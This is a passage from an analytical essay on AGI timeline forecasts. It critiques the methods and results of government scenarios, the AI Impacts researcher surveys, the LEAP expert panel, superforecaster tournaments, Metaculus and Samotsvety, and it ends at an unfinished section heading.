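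The new set has six uncertainties because peer reviewers wanted job losses treated separately from how widely people use AI. GO-Science groups its five scenarios by how fast AI improves.

| Pace compared with current trends | What AI can do by about 2030 | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Slows | Outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks | Slow Burn, Open Frontier |
| Continues | Matches most people at most cognitive tasks | Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy |
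| Takes off | Outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Take-Off |

GO-Science's glossary defines AGI as human-level or higher performance across most cognitive tasks. By that definition, AI reaches AGI by about 2030 in three of the five scenarios, although their summaries don't use the term. Two of these three require only that current trends continue, so GO-Science has in effect forecast that AGI, as its glossary defines it, will exist by about 2030 if they do. Elsewhere it cites a stricter definition, under which AGI can do any cognitive task a human can, and only the Take-Off scenario comes close to that.

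GO-Science says AGI could arrive before 2030 if developers can improve and scale up current techniques quickly enough, or "significantly later" if AGI needs a fundamentally new approach. AGI remains possible in the longer run even in its slow scenarios. In the outlook to 2040 for Slow Burn, companies keep looking for new designs, and institutions could be unprepared for a sudden breakthrough after years of modest progress.

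### Why the official dates moved

Official wording has moved from "at least decades" in 2016 to "before 2030" as one of two possibilities in 2026. However, most of the documents come from different bodies, and an organisation that chooses to write about AGI is probably more worried about it than one that doesn't. The two British editions make a fairer comparison because the same office used largely the same method. The 2023 edition included one system that might be AGI, while in the 2026 edition a continuation of trends was enough to meet the office's definition.

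The shift to earlier dates in official documents adds little to the case that AGI is near, because it followed a similar shift among the forecasters those documents relied on. Glenn, GO-Science in 2023, and Negele and colleagues all took their dates mainly from surveys, forecasting platforms and conversations with experts. Treating a survey of researchers and a government paper based on it as two pieces of evidence counts the same opinions twice. The RAND Europe report's checks on data, electricity and money are more independent, but they concern whether progress can continue and do not produce a date.

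### Can a range be wrong?

An obvious criticism of these forecasts is that they can't be proved wrong. The ranges "from 2025 to 2070 to never" and "before 2030 or significantly later" exclude almost nothing, so a minister who reads them learns only that experts disagree.

The scenarios are easier to test than the ranges because they describe particular abilities. In "AI Disappoints", the lowest of the 2023 scenarios, AI in 2030 still struggles with tasks that need several steps of reasoning, and only a few organisations have managed to use semi-autonomous agents. By June 2026, GO-Science was describing systems that reason through complex problems and carry out long tasks with little human help. It now assumes that, even in its slowest scenario, AI will become substantially more capable than it is today and write nearly all code by 2030. AI had passed the lowest 2023 scenario in less than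 three years, which suggests that the 2023 team had not allowed for enough progress.

Officials can also use scenarios to test a policy without any probabilities. GO-Science calls this stress testing, and it is the strongest argument for its method. Suppose a ministry is considering a large programme to train junior programmers. In Slow Burn, AI writes nearly all code and the most junior jobs suffer first. In Transformation Economy, companies in many sectors have almost stopped hiring at entry level. The programme looks doubtful in both scenarios, so the ministry should probably redesign it, whichever is more likely.

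The method is much less helpful when the right decision depends on the scenario. Suppose a safety measure costs £1 billion and would prevent £50 billion of damage, but only in Take-Off. On average, it pays for itself if the chance of Take-Off is above 2%. Somebody has to judge whether it is, and if GO-Science declines, an official who knows less about AI will do it, perhaps without writing the judgement down.

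When Britain's Department of Health and Social Care adapted the 2026 scenarios, it assumed AI would be highly capable and used only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. It reasoned that how the country used advanced AI would matter more for health and care than whether such AI would exist. That may be a sensible way to find weak points in a plan, but it doesn't test the plan against slower progress. If the scenarios had been published with rough probabilities for the three rates of progress, the department could have seen how likely the futures it left out were.

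## Surveys of AI researchers

Many of the official dates originated in surveys of AI researchers. Donald Michie, a British computer scientist, asked colleagues about human-level machines in 1973, and by January 2015 AI Impacts knew of twelve surveys on when such machines would arrive. The best known of the early ones is a poll that the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran in 2012 and 2013. Their median respondent gave a 50% chance that by 2040 machines would be able to do most human jobs as well as a typical person. Some respondents were attending a conference on AGI, and people who go to such conferences probably find AGI more plausible than other researchers do.

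### Four surveys with almost the same questions

AI Impacts tries to avoid this problem by writing to every author it can reach who recently published at certain leading venues, rather than choosing the experts itself. Katja Grace led its surveys in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The first two covered NeurIPS and ICML, two large machine-learning conferences (AI Impacts, *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2022). The third added three more conferences and a journal, which roughly quadrupled the number of respondents (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024).

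AI Impacts ran the fourth survey in December 2024 but did not publish it until September 2026. The Hungarian business news site Portfolio gives the main results in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

| Fieldwork | Respondents | Response rate | 50% chance of HLMI by | 50% chance of FAOL by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | About 2138 |
| June–August 2022 | 738 | About 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
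| Autumn 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 responses, but the 2024 figure of 1,580 excludes people it had invited by mistake. Some publications, including Portfolio, give 2059 as the 2022 survey's date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). AI Impacts first reported that year, but small changes to its code and data cleaning later moved the date to 2060. The 2019 GovAI survey doesn't belong in the table because its designers reworded many of the questions and changed the definition of HLMI.

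The forecast date for HLMI hardly changed between 2016 and 2022, then moved 13 years earlier in about fourteen months. During those months, OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4, and governments began to discuss regulating AI. Grace and her team had also started inviting authors from the four extra venues, but found that this made no notable difference to the answers. By December 2024 the date had moved another five years earlier. The researchers thought HLMI was 45 years away in 2016 and 18 years away in 2024.

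Researchers' forecasts for particular tasks changed much less. In 2022 and 2023, AI Impacts asked when AI would be able to do the same 32 tasks. On average, the forecast date for a task moved only one year earlier, and 11 of the 32 dates moved later. It is odd that researchers moved their HLMI forecast 13 years earlier while barely changing their forecasts for the steps towards it. One possible reason is that ChatGPT convinced them that a single system could learn many different tasks, which would bring HLMI closer without making any one task much easier. Another is that people's answers about a distant and hard-to-imagine event mostly reflect how excited they are about AI at the time. This second reason is hard to dismiss because the forecast date for full automation of labour (FAOL) moved 48 years earlier in the same fourteen months.

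The median also doesn't show how soon researchers thought HLMI and FAOL might arrive. In 2023 the combined forecast gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and a 10% chance of FAOL by 2037.

### From three answers to one date

Each respondent enters three numbers. AI Impacts uses these answers to construct the curve from which it takes its headline date, and respondents never see that curve.

Consider someone who, in 2023, gives HLMI a 10% chance of arriving within 5 years, a 50% chance within 20 and a 90% chance within 50. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, shows that these were the median answers to the three questions. The gamma distribution that AI Impacts fits to such answers has a density, *t* years after the survey, that is proportional to

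*t*^(*k*−1) × *e*^(−*t*/*θ*)

The shape *k* controls how lopsided the distribution is, and the scale *θ* stretches it along the time axis. The fitting program searches for the *k* and *θ* that minimize the squared gaps between the curve and the three answers. For this respondent, *k* = 1.5 and *θ* = 17 years fit closely, giving a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 88% within 50. The curve also gives probabilities for years not covered by the questions, such as 24% by 2033 and 58% by 2047.

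The next step is to average the curves. Suppose five respondents' curves give HLMI a 1%, 5%, 20%, 60% and 95% chance of arriving by 2043. The group's figure for 2043 is the mean, about 36%. The headline date is the year in which the mean reaches 50%.

### How much depends on the averaging

Adamczewski reanalysed the 2023 answers to see how much these choices matter, and found an obvious fault in the curve fitting. A gamma distribution has only two adjustable numbers, so it can match any two of a respondent's answers but usually not all three. When it can't, the program tends to match two exactly and ignore the third. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Adamczewski judged more than 15% of the fits extremely poor.

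When he replaced the gamma distributions with more flexible curves that passed through all three answers, the combined result hardly changed. He doesn't fully understand why, but it may be because most of the original fits were acceptable.

The choice between mean and median makes a bigger difference. In the example above, the median of the five probabilities is 20%, far below the mean of 36%, because two confident people pull the mean up. In the real data, most respondents likewise give low probabilities for early years and a minority give high ones, so the mean is above the median. For later years, most are nearly certain that HLMI will have arrived, and a sceptical minority pulls the mean down. The median therefore starts lower and ends higher than the mean, which makes the group look more certain about when HLMI will come.

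There are good arguments for both the mean and the median. The mean takes every answer into account, but it barely changes if one respondent answers 0.1% instead of 1%, a tenfold difference. Some statisticians prefer the geometric mean of the odds, which gives such differences more weight. Adamczewski could not use it on the survey data because many respondents answered exactly 0% or 100%, and an answer like that overrides all the others. He chose the median mainly for convenience and described his confidence that it was an improvement as "very low".

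He also merged the HLMI and FAOL answers with equal weight, because he considered both questions to be about the same event. The table compares his result with AI Impacts' original curves.

| Curve for the 2023 survey | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, original method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, original method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both merged, Adamczewski's method | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

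Adamczewski reads 2110 off the FAOL curve, while Grace and colleagues report 2116. The 2843 date is so late because it comes from averaging respondents' probabilities. As long as a large minority think full automation is very unlikely, the mean can't reach 80%, however certain everyone else is.

The move from 2047 to 2073 comes almost entirely from merging the HLMI and FAOL questions. When Adamczewski applies his way of fitting and averaging to each question separately, he gets nearly the same 50% years as the original method. Whether to merge them is a judgement about what the questions mean, and he was only moderately confident about it, so it would be a mistake to treat 2073 as the corrected date. More usefully, he suggests replacing the single year with a statement that the experts thought full automation unlikely (20%) by 2048 and probable (80%) by 2103.

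### Asking for a year or for a probability

AI Impacts asks one randomly chosen group of respondents for the year by which high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) has a given probability of arriving, and a second group for the probability that it will arrive by a given year. If respondents had a settled view of when HLMI would arrive, the two groups would give roughly the same forecast.

In 2023 the first group's combined forecast reached 50% after 17 years and the second group's after 34. The raw answers also differ. The middle column below gives the second group's median answers, and the last column gives the values of the gamma curve calculated above from the first group's median answers.

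| Years after the 2023 survey | Median answer when asked for a probability | Curve from the median answers when asked for a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 24% |
| 20 | 30% | 50% |
| 40 | 50% | 81% |

AI Impacts found the same effect in its earlier surveys. Grace and colleagues don't know which version is more accurate, so they give the two equal weight. The published date of 2047 therefore combines the answers of one group that effectively said 2040 and another that said 2057.

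One possible cause is that the first version leaves no easy way to express doubt that HLMI will ever arrive. Someone with that doubt can answer "10% within 40 years" but has to invent a year for the 90% point. Some people apparently typed huge numbers, since the mean answer for the 90% point was about 457,000 years, while the median was 50. Others may have picked a large round number, which would make them look more confident than they were.

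Despite this problem, forecasts became shorter between the two surveys. Even the group with the longer forecast in 2023 gave 34 years, compared with 37 years for both groups combined in 2022.

### Asking about tasks or about occupations

The gap between HLMI and FAOL is much larger. It was 69 years in 2023 and, according to Portfolio, still 56 in 2024. AI Impacts' researchers say they don't know why it is so large, but that the different definitions and wording may explain part of it.

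Grace and colleagues suggest several possible reasons:

- Only the HLMI question tells people to assume that science continues without major disruption, so some of the FAOL answers may allow for a war or other catastrophe.
- People may think of physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task".
- Some may be thinking about when employers will actually replace their workers, although both questions tell them not to.
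- People reach the FAOL question only after they have given dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and have named an occupation that they think will be among the last to go.

The last reason seems the most promising, because people can easily agree that machines will do "every task" some day without picturing any of those tasks. Someone who has just thought about surgeons, and then about whatever job seems hardest to automate, has a much clearer idea of what full automation would require. The largest group of answers to the question about the last occupation fell under computing and mathematics, the respondents' own field.

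If this explanation is right, the later date may come from more careful thought, though that doesn't make it more accurate. Thinking about particular jobs can also lead people to imagine today's AI struggling with each one and forget that a general system might learn them all at about the same time. AI Impacts could test the explanation by asking some people about the four occupations before the HLMI question and asking others the FAOL question without asking about the occupations first.

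Sarma and colleagues' review makes the gap look more reasonable than it is, because it uses Müller and Bostrom's definition of HLMI as a machine that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". Doing most jobs as well as a typical person is easier than doing all of them better and more cheaply, so an earlier date for HLMI would make sense under that definition.

Readers usually hear about only the earlier date. Adamczewski checked 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey and found seven that gave at least one of the two dates. Six gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both. This is his main argument for merging the answers, since publishing both dates lets people pick the one they like. But quoting both dates together would be better, because a merged date hides the survey's most important finding about its respondents, that their forecasts depend heavily on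 how the question is asked.

### How settled the answers are

Asking AI researchers about "occupations" instead of "tasks" changes their forecast date by 69 years, while developments in AI between the 2022 and 2023 surveys moved the date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by only 13. Most AI researchers probably don't have a date in mind before they take the survey, and make one up from whatever the question brings to mind.

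Respondents also disagree with each other far more than the headline result suggests. With the two questions merged, a quarter of respondents gave full automation less than a 1% chance by 2048, and another quarter gave it more than 60%. For FAOL alone, Adamczewski found that the probabilities given for 2080 split into one cluster near 0% and another near 100%, so an average of around 50% matches almost no one's view. The narrow band around AI Impacts' published curve can mislead because it shows how precisely AI Impacts has measured the average. A band containing 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the whole chart.

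AI researchers don't seem to know how much their forecasts differ. In 2023, Grace et al. asked them how much their views on when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would arrive differed from a typical colleague's, and 44% answered "not much" and only 10% "a lot".

The trend is more reliable than any single date. AI Impacts has used nearly the same wording each time, so any bias the wording creates towards early or late dates has probably been in the same direction in every survey. The move from about 2060 to 2042 is then a real change of opinion among people who publish at these venues, even if neither year is a good forecast.

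### Who replies

In 2024, nine out of ten people AI Impacts invited to its survey did not take part. If people who reply expect AGI sooner than those who don't reply, the results are biased, and surveying more people in the same way does not reduce that bias.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticises the 2023 survey and connects it with effective altruism, a movement increasingly concerned about AI as a threat to humanity. Grace answered this and other criticisms in AI Impacts' *FAQ* in October 2025. She says the survey's 15% response rate is normal for its size and kind, citing an analysis of 199 surveys that suggests a rate of about 10% when more than 20,000 people are invited. Another recent survey of AI researchers, by O'Donovan and colleagues, had a 4% response rate.

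AI Impacts took several steps to keep researchers' opinions from affecting who took part. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and respondents received $50. In 2022 Grace tried different combinations of logos and affiliations on the invitation and saw no consistent effect on who replied, though she says this was not a careful experiment. About 95% of people who answered any question in 2023 reached the end, so few can have quit because the content annoyed them.

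AI Impacts also compared respondents with non-respondents. In the journal version of the 2023 paper, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report that most groups replied at similar rates. But people who took their first degree in Asia were only 84% as likely to reply as the average researcher, and they expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else. A fully representative sample would therefore have given a slightly earlier date. For example, if 40% of the people invited had studied in Asia, they would have made up about 34% of the respondents, and correcting for this would move the result by less than a year.

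Most of Grace's critics worry that people alarmed by AI are more eager to respond to her surveys, which would inflate the estimates of extinction risk. Her best evidence against serious bias is that respondents who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median risk, 5%, as the whole group. This answers those critics well, but it doesn't rule out bias in the forecast dates. People who are impressed by AI progress but not alarmed by it might also be eager to respond, and the check on extinction risk wouldn't detect them.

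Another gap in the sample probably has the opposite effect, making the median forecast later. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts thinks that the 2024 survey under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues it uses. These researchers work with the most advanced systems, and GO-Science found in 2023 that several of them thought AGI possible within five to ten years. Including more of them would have improved the forecast only if their inside knowledge outweighs the bias from their enthusiasm and financial interest.

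### Knowing AI and knowing how to forecast

The respondents are experts in AI, but nothing suggests that they are unusually good at forecasting. Grace and colleagues acknowledge this, citing research showing that specialists often forecast poorly even in their own subject. They also point out that when answers differ this much, most must be far from correct.

They have two replies. The first is that the average of many poor guesses can be quite accurate, because individual errors cancel out. This is true only when the errors are independent. If everyone reads the same news about ChatGPT, or if a question's wording pushes everyone towards an early year, the error stays in the average no matter how many people respond. The two framing effects are direct evidence of shared errors, and Grace and colleagues accept that framing effects cast doubt on the combined forecasts as well as the individual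 ones.

The second reply, which Grace gives in the FAQ, is that guessing is unavoidable. A government deciding whether to regulate AI is already guessing how it will develop, and the guesses of thousands of informed people are often better than the unstated guess of whoever is in charge. She recommends treating the numbers as rough estimates and a reason for closer study. That is a sensible use of them, and more modest than what many people who quote "2047" have in mind.

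The pattern of revisions is another reason to doubt the forecasts. Good forecasters change their minds when they learn something, but they shouldn't be able to predict in which direction, because if they expected to choose an earlier date next year, they could choose it now. Each new survey has given an earlier date for HLMI. The first revision was only a year, so only two have been large. AI progress may have surprised researchers both times, but forecasters who react too slowly to evidence would also tend to make large revisions in the same direction.

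### The age of the latest answers

In the October 2025 FAQ, Grace described the 2024 results as "coming soon". They came out eleven months later, when the answers were about 21 months old. Portfolio mentions the delay but does not discount the results because of it.

The delay matters for the forecast dates. The HLMI median moved 13 years earlier between the summer of 2022 and the autumn of 2023, a shorter period than the delay. The respondents in December 2024 had not seen AI's olympiad results of 2025 or any of the systems released in 2026, so the 2042 date is best read as what researchers thought at the end of 2024. If they have kept reacting to progress as they did in 2023 and 2024, they would give an earlier date today, but their old answers don't show how much earlier.

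A small poll from October 2026 is more recent but much weaker evidence. The news site Cybernews questioned 103 people who had contributed to papers on AI, including papers not yet peer-reviewed. *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, an article on the Romanian technology site Playtech, reports that 22% thought AGI already existed, 24% expected it within two years, 19% expected it in three to five years, and 4% thought it impossible. Cybernews defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. This standard is far easier to meet than HLMI, so the poll can't show how far the HLMI date has moved since 2024.

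### Whether present methods are enough

Researchers' doubts about whether current approaches will lead to AGI may be more informative than the dates they predict. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, surveyed researchers for a 2025 panel report on the future of the field. Of the 475 respondents, 76% thought that scaling up current AI approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI.

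The AAAI asked about a method rather than a date, although people often quote this figure as evidence that AGI is far away. A researcher who thinks scaling will fail might expect someone to find the missing idea next year, or never. It's also unclear what counts as a current approach. By 2025 developers were training models on the models' own attempts at problems as well as on human writing, and respondents might disagree about whether this is scaling or the kind of new idea that scaling needed.

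In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked the AI Impacts respondents how much less AI would have progressed over the past decade if only half as much of each of five inputs had been available. The respondents thought a slower fall in the cost of computing would have held AI back the most, but that halving funding, training data, researchers' effort or progress in algorithms would also have held it back substantially. Grace and colleagues warn that some people may have misunderstood the question, because suspiciously many answered exactly 0% or 100%.

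The Cybernews poll asked 103 researchers both when AGI would arrive and whether present methods were enough to achieve it. Of these, 52% said that AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough, 19% thought that present methods were enough, and 26% thought that they might be. Since 66% said that AGI already existed or would arrive within five years, at least 19 researchers must have held that view while also saying that AGI needed a breakthrough.

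## Forecasting panels and prediction platforms

Surveys like AI Impacts' collect forecasts from thousands of researchers once, without measuring which of them forecast well. Forecasting panels and platforms try to address both limitations. They either question the same people repeatedly or leave a question open so that forecasters can revise their answers, and they score those answers once the outcome is known. Many also ask for written reasons, which can show that two people who gave the same number disagree in their reasoning. Some recruit people for their forecasting record rather than their knowledge of AI.

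All of this helps most with questions that are resolved within a year or two, and much less with AGI, because nobody has been scored on a forecast of when it will arrive.

### Who sits on the LEAP panel

The Forecasting Research Institute started LEAP in June 2025 and plans to run monthly waves of questions through 2028. When it published its first results that November, the panel had 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. More than half of the computer scientists were professors, and 20 of the industry members worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. The policy group included people from organizations with different views on AI, such as Brookings, AI Now, GovAI and Epoch AI. The institute also asks 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public the same questions.

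Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, analysed the first three waves, including 1.7 million words of written reasons. They found that about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. As an example of the disagreement, the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous unsolved problems in mathematics, while a quarter of the experts put the chance at 81% or more and another quarter at 30% or less. Because individual experts were also uncertain, even someone who knew which expert to trust would face a wide range of outcomes.

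The experts' professions don't explain the disagreement. The institute compared the four groups' answers to many questions and found statistically significant differences in 32 of 408 comparisons (7.8%), when chance alone would produce about 5%. This is surprising because economists have a reputation for doubting AI and company staff for believing in it. But the panel included only 20 people from the five leading companies, too few to reliably detect a difference between them and everyone else.

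Asking the same people a question again shows whether they have changed their minds. AI Impacts' surveys can't show this because a different set of researchers replies each time. LEAP asked in its first wave, and again nine months later, how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040, on a scale where 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as the credit card, and 8 is a "technology of the century", such as electricity. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the Forecasting Research Institute found that the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' rose further, from 7.50 to 7.89.

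### The 2026 forecast and its arithmetic

In its eighth wave, in April and May 2026, LEAP asked when AGI would arrive, using the demanding definition described earlier, whose standard is a 90th-percentile professional. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. The experts' median date for that agreement, assuming it happens, was 2050. The superforecasters' medians were 80% and 2047.

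The experts also gave a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065, again assuming that it happens before 2100. Allowing for the 20% chance that it doesn't, these fall to 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065.

| Year | Experts' chance by then, if before 2100 | Approximate chance by then |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

On these figures, the experts give less than even odds that the panel will agree by 2050 that AGI exists, so the headline "experts predict AGI in 2050" misreports the result. Their overall probability reaches 50% in the year when the conditional probability reaches 62.5%, because 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. That year falls between 2050 and 2065, probably in the late 2050s.

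The mistake is easy to make because the institute's own heading for the result mentions "a median forecast that it will occur by 2050", while the condition appears only in the text below. A footnote in the same post also describes AGI differently, as AI that beats "the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks". Beating the best person is harder than beating the 90th percentile, so a reader who relies on the footnote will have the wrong event in mind.

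The 40% is only approximate, because the expert who gave the median chance of AGI before 2100 may not be the one who gave the median year.

| Panelist | AGI before 2100 | By 2050, if before 2100 | By 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 98% | 50% | 49% |
| Second | 80% | 30% | 24% |
| Third | 50% | 70% | 35% |
| Median | 80% | 50% | 35% |

Multiplying the two medians gives 40%, but the median of the panelists' actual forecasts for 2050 is 35%. The third panelist causes the gap. She doubts that anyone will build AGI this century but thinks that, if someone does, present methods will have been nearly enough, so it will come early. A different mix of answers could push the true figure above 40%. The institute could settle this by multiplying each panelist's two answers, then publishing the median of the results.

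LEAP has since turned to other subjects. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) describes the ninth wave, which covered catastrophes, cybercrime and authoritarian government. The institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* describes the tenth, which ran until 7 July 2026 and covered possible benefits. Neither publication's highlights include a new date for AGI. Both waves instead asked panelists to assume slow or rapid progress by 2030 and forecast what would follow. For instance, the median expert put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Such forecasts may be more useful to a government than another estimate of the date.

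### Letting the panel decide whether AGI exists

People will probably disagree about whether an AGI forecast came true. LEAP lets a majority of its panel decide.

Asking experts to predict the other panelists' answers lets the institute score forecasts that it otherwise couldn't. It also helps when an expert will call progress "rapid" whatever happens, because the institute can still reward that expert for correctly predicting what the others will say.

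The drawback is that panelists have to forecast their colleagues' judgments as well as the technology. Someone who expects AGI in 2040 but thinks half the panel will deny it for years should answer 2045 or later. The arrangement also requires a panel to still exist at that point, but the institute plans waves only through 2028, and the median answer is 2050. Somebody would have to assemble a new panel, and today's forecasters can't know who would be on it.

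The institute itself misinterpreted answers to this kind of question in its first report. It had described slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030, and asked what percentage of panelists would then choose each description as the best match. The average expert's answer for "rapid" was 23%, which the institute reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

Two readers objected that a share of votes is not a probability. A candidate who expects 55% of the vote might have a 90% chance of winning. On LEAP's question, suppose a panelist gives rapid progress a 20% chance. She thinks 90% of the panel will recognise it if it happens, and 15% will claim to see it if it doesn't. The share she should expect is 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 15%, or 30%. That is her best answer because the institute scores this question by squared error. Reading her 30% as a probability would overstate the chance she gives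 rapid progress by half.

The institute accepted the criticism and changed the wording. The report now says that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. But at least one superforecaster on the panel said he had misread the question and given a probability, and others probably did the same, so the 23% still mixes estimates of how many panelists would choose the scenario with estimates of how likely it is. One reader also complained that even the "slow" scenario was ambitious, with household robots that make coffee and load dishwashers. The institute replied that panelists were choosing the closest match and could pick "slow" if they expected even less progress.

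The AGI question of 2026 avoids the main fault, because it asks for the probability that a majority will agree, but the heading of its summary leaves out a condition. Another later summary also drew a complaint. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), Good Judgment objects that the institute's post on the fifth wave called superforecasters "bullish" about AI's forecasting ability when the full report was much more qualified. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has a commercial interest in how they are described. Even so, it is worth reading the exact question before relying on a LEAP number.

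### The superforecasters of 2022

Before LEAP, the institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022, in which superforecasters and specialists forecast threats to humanity and tried to persuade each other. One question asked how likely it was that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI existed. The median superforecaster gave this a 1% chance by 2030, 21% by 2050 and 75% by 2100. The AI specialists thought it considerably more likely by 2050.

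People still cite these figures as "what superforecasters think", but they shouldn't. A comment on *The case for AGI by 2030* lists reasons to give them little weight: the forecasters answered before ChatGPT was released, badly misjudged the growth of computing power, didn't seem to know much about AI, and had earned their reputation by forecasting near-term political events.

Only the first of these is about the date, so the others might apply to LEAP's superforecasters too. Since 2022, superforecasters' estimate of the chance of AGI by 2100 has risen only from 75% to 80%, while their estimate for mid-century has roughly doubled, from 21% by 2050 to about 40% by 2047. The comparison is loose because the questions and the people differ, but it suggests that superforecasters already thought in 2022 that AGI would probably come and have mainly changed their minds about how soon.

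### Metaculus's moving medians

Metaculus users can revise their forecasts at any time until a question resolves. The easier of the platform's two AGI questions, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), sets four tests that need no robot. The harder one sets four stricter tests, including assembling a model car.

The July 2026 medians come from Metaculus' list of AGI questions. At that time, about 1,800 people had answered the easier question and about 1,900 had answered the harder one.

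| When Metaculus gave the median | "Weakly general" AI | "General" AI |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 (weak), February 2025 (general) | December 2026 | April 2030 |
| July 2025 (weak), August 2025 (general) | May 2027 | July 2032 |
| October 2025 | | June 2033 |
| Early 2026 | April 2028 | September 2032 |
| July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 |

Both medians are later than they were at the start of 2025. In December 2024, Metaculus users thought weakly general AI was about two years away, and in July 2026 they still thought it was about two years away. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* (2026) describes the same shift across the field. In late 2024 and early 2025, OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1 and o3, made people expect AGI sooner, but in the second half of 2025 their forecasts moved later again.

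The passage of time could also explain why the median moved from 2030 to 2032. In February 2025, the forecast for *When will the first general AI system be devised* had its 25% point in October 2026, its median in April 2030 and its 75% point in April 2038. Someone who accepted that forecast and then learned only that AGI hadn't arrived by October 2026 would rule out the first quarter of the probability. Their new median would be the original 62.5% point, halfway through the remaining probability, which falls in about 2033 or 2034. The users' actual median in July 2026 was October 2032, so the later date doesn't show that they had become more pessimistic about AI. If anything, they had become slightly more optimistic.

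They have not become more certain, though. The background text of Metaculus' easier question describes wide disagreement among experts and gives narrowing the range as an aim. On the harder question, the gap between the 25% and 75% points grew from under 12 years in February 2025 to nearly 17 in October 2025, when it ran from 2028 to 2045.

In August 2025, the crowd forecast for *When will the first general AI system be devised* gave only a 1.4% chance to dates after 2199, while LEAP's median expert gives a 20% chance that the panel won't agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Part of that gap must come from the different criteria, since LEAP's requires a panel to be persuaded, while the crowd's only requires a system to pass a list of tests.

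A system could also pass the tests without being AGI. A market on Manifold, a site where people bet with play money, is titled *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* It closes when Metaculus's harder question resolves, and it resolves "yes" if the market's creator doesn't feel comfortable calling the winning system AGI. The price implied a 76% chance of "yes", but this is very weak evidence because only seven people had traded and the outcome depends on the creator's subjective judgment. The underlying concern is still sound, because a developer could build a system around the four tests, including the one involving a robot, and settle the question with a machine that can't run a small office.

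The tests can also delay an answer. The easier question's SAT requirement is no longer much of an obstacle for AI that performs at olympiad level. Users still expect weakly general AI to take two years, but part of that may be the time needed for someone to run a single system through all four tests and publish the results.

Manifold also has a market, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, that copies Metaculus's harder question and its criteria. In April 2026, its traders' expected year was about 2036, four years later than the Metaculus median at the time. The two groups may not disagree, because Manifold's figure is an average, and a small chance of AGI in 2080 or 2090 makes an average later without changing the median. The market adds little evidence, since it has only 23 traders and doesn't use real money.

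### Samotsvety's eight forecasters

Samotsvety is a small group of forecasters known for its record on public forecasting questions. Its AGI forecast dates from 21 January 2023, though it often appears next to newer ones. Eight members met that day because Epoch had asked for an updated estimate. They defined AGI as a system that can pass a Turing test with hostile judges, against a person from the top 5% in general knowledge who can consult experts. They agreed to interpret this definition "in spirit" to avoid arguing about odd cases.

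On average, Samotsvety (2023) gave AGI a 31% chance of arriving by 2030, 63% by 2050 and 81% by 2100. The average year for a 50% chance was 2041. Unusually, the post lists every member's answers. Six of the eight members gave a year between 2034 and 2039, and the other two gave 2050 and 2060. Those two later answers put the average three years above the median of 2038.

The published year for a 90% chance of AGI, 2164, has a bigger problem because it averages only the six members who gave a year. The other two gave none because they thought a catastrophe might end human progress before anyone built AGI. Leaving out the members least confident that AGI would arrive makes the group look more hopeful than it was.

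Samotsvety had earlier forecast a 32% chance of AGI within 20 years, by late 2042. Its new forecast gave a 50% chance by about the same date. The post calls the earlier numbers "a bit lower", which understates the difference. Members said they had since thought more about the subject, used the latest systems and seen other people build on them. The new forecast predates GPT-4 and is too old to show what the same people think now.

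Samotsvety's forecast isn't fully independent either. The group thanks Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project among its contributors, and the reviews that Negele and colleagues used for the European Commission draw on the group's forecasts.

### Whether short-range skill carries over

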